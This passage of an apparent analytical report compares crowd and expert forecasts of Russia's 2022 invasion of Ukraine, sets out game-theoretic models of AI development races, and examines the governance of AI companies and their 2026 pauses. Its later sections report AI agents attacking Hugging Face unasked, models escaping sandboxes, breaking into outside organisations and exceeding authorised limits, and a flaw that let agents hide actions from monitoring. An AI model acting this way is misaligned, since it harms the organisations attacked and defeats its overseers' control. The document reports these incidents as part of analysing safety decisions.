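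The odds implied by these figures (the chance of an invasion divided by the chance of none) were about 0.54 in December, 1.08 in January and 8.1 in late February. News doubled the odds over the first five weeks and multiplied them by more than seven over the next five. In the second period Russia moved more forces towards Ukraine, and President Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. On 21 February Putin recognised two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine as independent states and ordered troops into them.

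The combined figures follow the news about preparations closely, though they do not record anyone's reasons. Such news has no obvious bearing on an argument from costs, because sanctions and an occupation would have been about as expensive in February as in December. An analyst who relied on those costs therefore had no reason to change the forecast, and could read each new deployment as a more elaborate bluff. Kagan and colleagues advised readers to look for solid evidence that Putin's thinking had changed before taking the apparent invasion plan at face value. The crowd treated the preparations themselves as evidence about his thinking, like the observer in the earlier example who sees a leader mobilise troops.

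The format also gave the crowd some advantages. Its members had to give a number, could revise it every day and knew that the site would score them. An expert who publishes an article has to defend a conclusion, and rarely publishes another article a week later to make a small change to it. Averaging also helped, because it could combine the views of people who thought an invasion would be madness with those of people who believed the American warnings.

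The crowd's record is still less impressive than the last figure suggests. On the squared-error score used in Friedman's survey of officials, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25, the December forecast scored 0.42, which is worse than a coin toss. The January forecast scored 0.23 and the late February one 0.01. An expert who had said 10% throughout would have scored 0.81. The crowd therefore beat the typical expert from the start, but became accurate only when little time was left to act on its forecast. Part of the gap between the crowd and the experts may come from a difference in the questions, because the experts were discussing an all-out invasion, while many people would have counted a smaller incursion as an invasion.

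American intelligence services had secret information about Russian plans, which neither group had. They correctly warned of an invasion months in advance, but knowing the plan did not make the US government good at predicting how the war would go.

### What one case can prove

A single surprise cannot show that a method is bad, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose an expert gave the invasion a 10% chance, and we thought the expert was equally likely to be well calibrated or so overconfident that events they rate at 10% happen 40% of the time. The invasion then raises the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 80%. This is a good reason to trust the expert less, but it leaves a 20% chance that the expert is well calibrated.

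The experts who were wrong had read the same research and used the same argument, so they were likely to be right or wrong together. Twenty forecasts of one invasion are therefore closer to one test than to twenty. Green's experiments have the same limitation, because the 101 forecasts by game theorists cover only eight conflicts.

The choice of case matters too. People study the forecasts of early 2022 because they failed. In the spring of 2021, Russia also massed a large force near Ukraine but withdrew much of it without invading. An analyst who expected no invasion because war would do Russia more harm than good would have been right that time, while one who predicted war at every build-up would have been wrong. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need forecasts written in advance for every serious build-up of recent decades, including those that ended without war.

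The case shows only that high costs do not guarantee that a leader will hold back, even when the government has every opportunity to learn about them. A forecast based on those costs therefore also needs an estimate of how likely the leader is to misjudge or accept them. If an analyst is 95% sure that an invasion would be a disaster for the attacker, but sees a 20% chance that the leader thinks otherwise and would attack, the chance of an invasion is at least 20%.

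The American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, which captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shows a partly different pattern. The day before, traders on the prediction market Polymarket had put the chance that Maduro would be out of power by the end of the month at less than 10%. As in 2022, most forecasters did not expect the leader to take the gamble. President Trump's acceptance of risk may partly explain the raid, because failure would have been dangerous and humiliating. But the raid achieved its immediate aim, so misplaced certainty is not needed to explain it. A forecast based on expense could also have been wrong because it considered invading and occupying Venezuela, which would have been very expensive, when Trump chose something much smaller. The market prices don't show which of these mistakes the traders made, or whether they made one at all, since events with a probability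 below 10% sometimes happen.

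## AI developers as players in a race

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals trade safety for speed to be first with a technology. The rivals may be AI companies or the states behind them. The worst loss in a race is a disaster that would hit every player, whoever caused it, whereas in the bargaining model each side's losses come from fighting the other. A race model still can't produce a forecast until someone estimates how much each player wants to be first, how dangerous it thinks racing is and what it expects the others to do. The experts who expected no invasion of Ukraine misjudged inputs of this kind.

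### Cutting precautions to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

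A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when:

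safety level = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

(If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when *µ* is 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

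| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, enmity and extra teams make a disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was never more dangerous than knowledge of them. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, because the second team would then have to cut its own precautions so far to win that the extra risk would cancel the gain. A leader with full enmity and a lead of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Knowing everyone's capabilities can still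 be safer than knowing only one's own when *µ* and *e* are both low.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar trade-off to states developing a dangerous military technology and compares the same three kinds of information. In its model, a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance produces a larger chance of victory. Revealing rivals' capabilities also has two opposing effects, one of which is that states that discover they are far apart compete less.

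The older model produces both effects. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* at 1, teams with no information about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. Once they learn each other's capabilities, a leader with a lead above 0.5 takes more care than before, and one with a smaller lead takes less. The average lead is only a third, so on balance the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Even without exact numbers, a forecaster can predict from this that a developer that discovers a rival close behind will cut precautions.

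A forecaster cannot use the model to predict when a developer would stop, because the model gives teams no option to decline to build the AI and counts a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or pause. The prize is worth 100, and they share it equally if both do the same. A disaster reduces each lab's payoff by 1,000, and its probability is 10% if one lab races, 12% if both race and zero if neither does. A lab that races alone has an expected payoff of 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = 0. The table also shows the payoffs if the probabilities are 2% and 4% instead of 10% and 12%.

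| What a lab can expect | Risk of 10% or 12% | Risk of 2% or 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 50 | 50 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0 | 80 |
| It pauses and the other races | −100 | −20 |
| Both labs race | −70 | 10 |

At the higher risks, a lab that expects the other to pause does better by pausing, for a payoff of 50 instead of 0. If it expects the other to race, it does better by racing, for a payoff of −70 instead of −100. Both labs pausing and both labs racing are therefore Nash equilibria. A lab that is unsure should pause if it puts the chance of the other pausing above 37.5%, and race otherwise.

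At the lower risks, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had paused.

The two columns differ only in how dangerous racing is, and a forecast depends on how dangerous the head of the lab thinks it is. With these stakes, the choice changes when the risk from racing alone reaches 5%. A head who puts that risk at 4% expects 60 from racing alone and will race even against a rival who is certain to pause, while one who puts it at 6% expects only 40 and will pause.

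A motive can have the same effect as a belief. In the earlier example with risks of 10% and 12%, suppose the head of each lab puts an extra value of 60 on personally being first, perhaps for the place in history. Racing alone is then worth 60 instead of 0, which beats the 50 from a joint pause, so both labs race again. This assumes that neither head feels first when the labs finish together. If a tie gave each an even chance of being first, the extra value would have to exceed 100 to have this effect.

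Both labs can end up racing even if their heads disagree about the risks. If one head believes the risks are lower, that lab will race whatever the other does. The other head may believe the risks are higher, but once it is clear that the rival will race, holding back yields −100 and racing yields −70, so the second lab races too.

Estimates of such risks can differ greatly among people working on the same project. Physicists in the Manhattan Project discussed whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, according to Polborn (2025) in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. On the way to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that it would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at about 10%. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could have calculated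 a limit as exact as Compton's pure fantasy, because the main danger was that the physicists were using the wrong model.

Beliefs about the rival matter just as much in the left-hand column. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that many Americans already describe a race with China, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American leader who assumes that China is determined to do so could start a race that neither side wanted.

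Players with the same incentives may also behave differently. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which lasts nine rounds on average, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe development always pays more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raises the company's chance of losing everything it has earned. Human players followed more varied strategies than leading language models, which went to extremes. Unlike in the game above, a company's unsafe choices endanger only its own earnings, so this game leaves out the fear that a rival will cause a shared disaster.

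### States that accelerate or hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon worked out the general conditions under which such a game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

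A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected benefits and pays *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries accelerate if *c* is 10. If *c* is 25, they face a coordination game like the two labs at the higher risks, in which each country holds back if it expects the other to.

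However large *c* is, a country will not hold back once its rival has accelerated, because it incurs *c* either way. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the two-lab game, a second racer added two percentage points. If it had added more than five, a lab would have done better to pause even against a rival that raced. Abraham and colleagues accept that the players' strategies could change if a second racer increased the risk.

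They also consider countries that invest repeatedly, earning something from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round, and *r* the amount by which a country at the baseline pace out-earns a lone accelerator in the meantime. If countries must stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *r*

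With *c* at 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *r* has to be only about 0.7, but if the chance is 50%, *r* has to be 6. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. At this value of *c*, restraint always requires careful development to be more profitable in the short run, which seems doubtful for companies that sell access to their latest models. The threat of a permanent race can also hold countries back if each can detect what the other has done and respond to it.

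Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest alone would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of the AI, everyone loses *C*. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

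In this model, unlike Armstrong's, *C* can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing. The table applies this model's formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty about the race | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
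| *W* = 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, a state will pause against a racing rival only if it thinks losing control would be about nine times as bad as a safe win would be good.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. With the assumptions in the first row, this outcome occurs if *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader can accept it because it still has a 62% chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier analysis of states and risky technologies, found that the laggard can be more cautious. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the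 risky technology unless it catches up.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, and a state that pauses can still win. Pausing therefore means building the technology slowly and with perfect safety, which is weaker than a moratorium in the usual sense. A ban that kept both states from building it would give them different payoffs and might be harder for them to accept.

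Their claim that states are moving towards a moratorium also rests on indirect evidence: open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that more people and governments took the danger seriously in 2023 and 2024, but it does not measure how bad any leader thinks losing control would be compared with losing the race. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition that the paper defends as feasible.

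### Competition between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies as the players. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the forecaster Bruce Bueno de Mesquita.) Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

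Their most surprising result is that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, whereas with fewer firms they expect to gain from it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. The two labs at the higher risks are in this position when both race, since each expects −70 but would expect −100 if it alone stopped.

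This helps to explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. They may also be sincere when they ask for regulation. In the two-lab game with risks of 2% and 4%, a rule that made both labs pause would raise each lab's expected payoff from 10 to 50, but a lab that paused alone would see its payoff fall to −20. So a forecaster should not take a company's call for binding rules as a sign that it will slow down on its own.

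In the Chicago model, one firm can still slow its competitors if it credibly commits to going slowly, since they should then slow down as well. In the two-lab game, such a commitment works at the higher risks, where a lab that knows its rival will pause prefers to pause too. It fails at the lower risks, because the rival prefers to race alone for a payoff of 80.

Modellers disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's own earlier model, a rivalry between two players can be the worst case. Players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in a later contest for a prize, and the probability of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A small loosening then improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to:

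(*N* − 1) / *N*²

where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because in a crowded contest one player's extra strength is less likely to decide who wins. The Chicago model gets the opposite result by letting extra firms shift resources from safety to speed. A forecaster who hears that another company has entered the race therefore can't say which way the risk will move without knowing which description fits the industry better.

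In the equilibrium of Polborn's model, every player chooses the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up part of its chance of winning without reducing the risk. The player that values winning most therefore determines by itself which levels of safety can last, so one unusually ambitious developer could set the standard for the whole industry.

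Two other models from 2026 follow a race over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. In one pattern it describes, the firm that is behind always races. The leader runs ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The leader's pause would then be weak evidence of what it will do once its rival draws level. Under some conditions, however, two firms that start level with safety research will race forever. This can happen even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI can.

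In an illustrative calculation from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources devoted to research would stretch it to 69 months. The labs move too fast because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when that chance is 25%.

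The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the labs to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because in his model teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves.

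### When one optimist is enough

Rivalry isn't the only reason a dangerous technology may come out too early. Suppose several developers all want what is best for the world, and each can release a system whose effects nobody can reverse. The release would do more harm than good, but they judge it separately and sometimes make mistakes. If each of *n* developers would wrongly release it with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then:

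probability that somebody releases it = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 10%, the probability is 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when the group is not biased or selfish, because the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that estimate is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group.

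The 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants became the country's most hated pest.

The same formula applies when a pause works only if every company joins. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41% of the time. When any developer can release a technology, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released, unlike in the earlier committee example, where every member had a veto and the most cautious one decided whether to escalate.

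The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that companies' errors are independent. Companies that rely on the same safety tests may all make the same mistake, and if they always did, the risk with five of them would still be 10%. Real companies' errors are probably partly correlated, since the companies share much of their evidence but interpret it differently.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, makes a theoretical objection, pointing out that the curse arises only if people act naively on their own impressions. A rational developer would realise that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that in that case the others must have a worse opinion of the release than it does. Bostrom and colleagues had made much the same point in the working paper. In one of their examples, the true value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation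 of 1. One person deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. If two people can each act but cannot communicate, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could do this calculation.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games played by members of the public. In each case, everyone who could bring about a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

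Participants often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, although other people might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes declined to act even when acting seemed desirable. They still usually acted too often, as the curse predicts, but the fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high.

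Few people head the leading AI companies, and they know that the stakes are high, so this evidence suggests they would be less prone to the curse than a large group. However, participants in the experiments shared a goal, whereas an AI company also profits from being first. A company head who expects a rival to release something similar soon may also not feel solely responsible for the result. Either difference could weaken the restraint that Lewis and colleagues observed.

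### Companies and countries as single actors

People who build race models openly acknowledge how much they simplify. Roussel and colleagues list among their paper's limitations that "we treat nations themselves as rational actors". They note that a country's policy comes from many people playing strategic games of their own. The party in power in the United States, for instance, faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer policies that conflict with the country's long-term interests.

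Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow the priorities governments set, and that both governments have the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers. They acknowledge that private companies are also players in the race, and that real governments may disagree about the benefits and dangers even when they have the same evidence. Accounting for either could change the strategies the players choose.

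Models of competition between firms avoid the first of these assumptions, but they also treat a company as one decision-maker. This is more realistic for a company whose founder controls the board than for a country. The founder's gains and losses may still differ from the company's, as a leader's can differ from the country's in Jackson and Morelli's model of political bias. If directors, investors or senior researchers can block a decision, the company's choice may depend on bargaining among them, as in Allison's account of Kennedy's advisers.

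Polborn lets players value winning differently but assumes they agree on how likely a given level of risk-taking is to cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger, but they use a single cost for both players in their equations and leave differing beliefs to future research. If a company replaced a chief executive who thought the risk of racing was 10% with one who thought it was 2%, the modeller would have to change the numbers for that company, even though its technology and market had not changed.

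## What the heads of AI companies have decided, and what predicts it

Five American companies lead the race to build advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A forecaster has to know who, if anyone, can overrule or replace the head of each company before deciding whose beliefs to study. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can vote out any director who tries to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

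### Who can overrule the chief executive

| Company | Who controls the board | Can anyone remove the head? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors of the business | Yes, the board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors, and seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Yes, the board |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet | Yes, the board |
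| Meta | Zuckerberg, who holds about three-fifths of the votes | Not against his will |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | Not against his will |

Anthropic had to describe its arrangements in detail before it joined the stock market on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of share, only one of which the public can buy. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the co-founders direct their 50.1% through a joint company in which each has one vote, so any four of the seven can decide. Because they own almost equal numbers of ordinary shares, between 241 and 245 million each, beliefs would probably explain more of any split between them than money would.

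The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through those directors. The founders also have a say on the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the nominating and governance committee.

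In Weeks's classification of autocracies, Meta and xAI look like personalist regimes, and Anthropic looks more like a party whose senior members can remove the leader. But even Zuckerberg and Musk have less freedom than a dictator, because an engineer who disagrees with them can join a rival the next week, whereas a general who refuses an order may go to prison. Building frontier models also takes a great deal of other people's money. Courts can make a controlling founder pay for decisions that shareholders could not stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives the example of Meta, which fought off activist shareholders over children's safety for years and then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

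Governments have less control over AI companies than over their own armies. American law does not yet require a company to get permission before it trains a model. The head of an AI company can stop a training run within hours, whereas a head of state who orders an attack depends on thousands of officials to carry it out.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, the largest, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned with a mostly new board.

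A race model treats OpenAI as one player and does not predict who runs it. The directors dismissed a successful chief executive when employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. An analyst who thought only about incentives would have expected them to keep him. But three of the four directors held no shares, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission. The employees and Microsoft did have money at stake, and they forced the board to reinstate him.

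Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and the fourth director, explained his part in the dismissal under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of consistently lying, and had been considering the dismissal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from one colleague. This resembles the siloed institutions that Jost described, in which a report reaches the decision-maker without anyone else checking it. Sutskever was testifying two years later and had reason to justify himself, but his account suggests that the dismissal had more to do with whether the directors could trust Altman than with how fast to race.

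An outsider would have needed to know about the memo to predict the dismissal. The return was much easier to predict, because by the following Monday the number of employees who had signed the letter was public.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, wrote in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

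OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, for the second time in three months, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. In one case they found digital keys to Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) connects the pause to a different event, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

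During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October, about a week after announcing the pause, but didn't tell the public until 23 October. For those three weeks, a forecaster relying on public information would have wrongly thought that training was still paused.

In the earlier game between two labs, a lab has more reason to pause when it comes to see racing as more dangerous, so the model correctly predicts the direction of OpenAI's decision. But at the higher risks, a lab should pause only if it expects its rival to pause too, and OpenAI paused in September without such assurance. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable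 standards, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost".

A simpler explanation is that an escaped agent harms OpenAI before it harms anyone else. Suppose another serious escape would cost the company 100 in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. If a short pause costs 5 and cuts the chance of an escape from 20% to 10%, it saves an expected 10, so it is worthwhile even if the company cares nothing about the rest of the world and expects every rival to carry on. A pause of about a week fits this calculation well, but it also fits sincere alarm, so the pause alone is weak evidence of what Altman wants.

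Much the same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A model of the AI race in which only speed is rewarded would predict a release. But Astra could have harmed customers who gave it access to their systems, and OpenAI might have had to pay for the damage, so it may also have had a financial reason not to release it.

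### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts. In that model, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and a company that has promised to stop while rivals catch up has a strong incentive to withdraw the promise.

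Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, although it did not have a large lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors.

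Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wrote that neither a safety nor a security failure had caused Anthropic's delay.

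Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic released products as usual, including updates to its top models ten days before its stock market listing. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The post concedes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real.

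The prospectus also weakens the theory that the delay was marketing. Anthropic disclosed before the listing that the delay might reduce its revenue, when any bad news could have lowered the share price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion, and that Amodei called some of the delays costly.

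A purely commercial motive could still explain part of it. Anthropic spent some of the six weeks protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A rival that stole them would get the product for free, so a company that wanted only to stay ahead might accept a short delay to make theft harder. That does not explain why Anthropic also held back releases or moved its most senior capabilities staff. The founders' control of the votes helps explain how Amodei could take these steps, because outside shareholders could not have overruled him.

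### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to the one on evaluators.

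Altman agreed that the industry had to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk first replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes supported the argument without committing him to any policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

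As in the two-lab game, a selfish company that keeps racing can have as much reason as a worried one to want a rule that slows everyone. A company also loses nothing by asking for a law that it does not expect to pass, and this appeal had little chance of success. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

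Fearon distinguishes announcements from signals that involve sacrifice. Agreeing with Amodei on social media involved no sacrifice, but letting evaluators in involves some, because they may find embarrassing problems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI, found new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

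The appeals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Hours later OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that one measure of progress would be perplexity, which is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The main difference between the proposals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that Amodei would leave the decision to the law, while OpenAI would leave it to an agreement among companies. OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

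OpenAI also promised to publish its own perplexity figures. These are commercially sensitive, so the promise is a real concession, but it may not make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, companies that learn how close their rivals are often take fewer precautions. OpenAI's figures may not show clearly how close it is to its rivals, though, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

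### What the executives say they want

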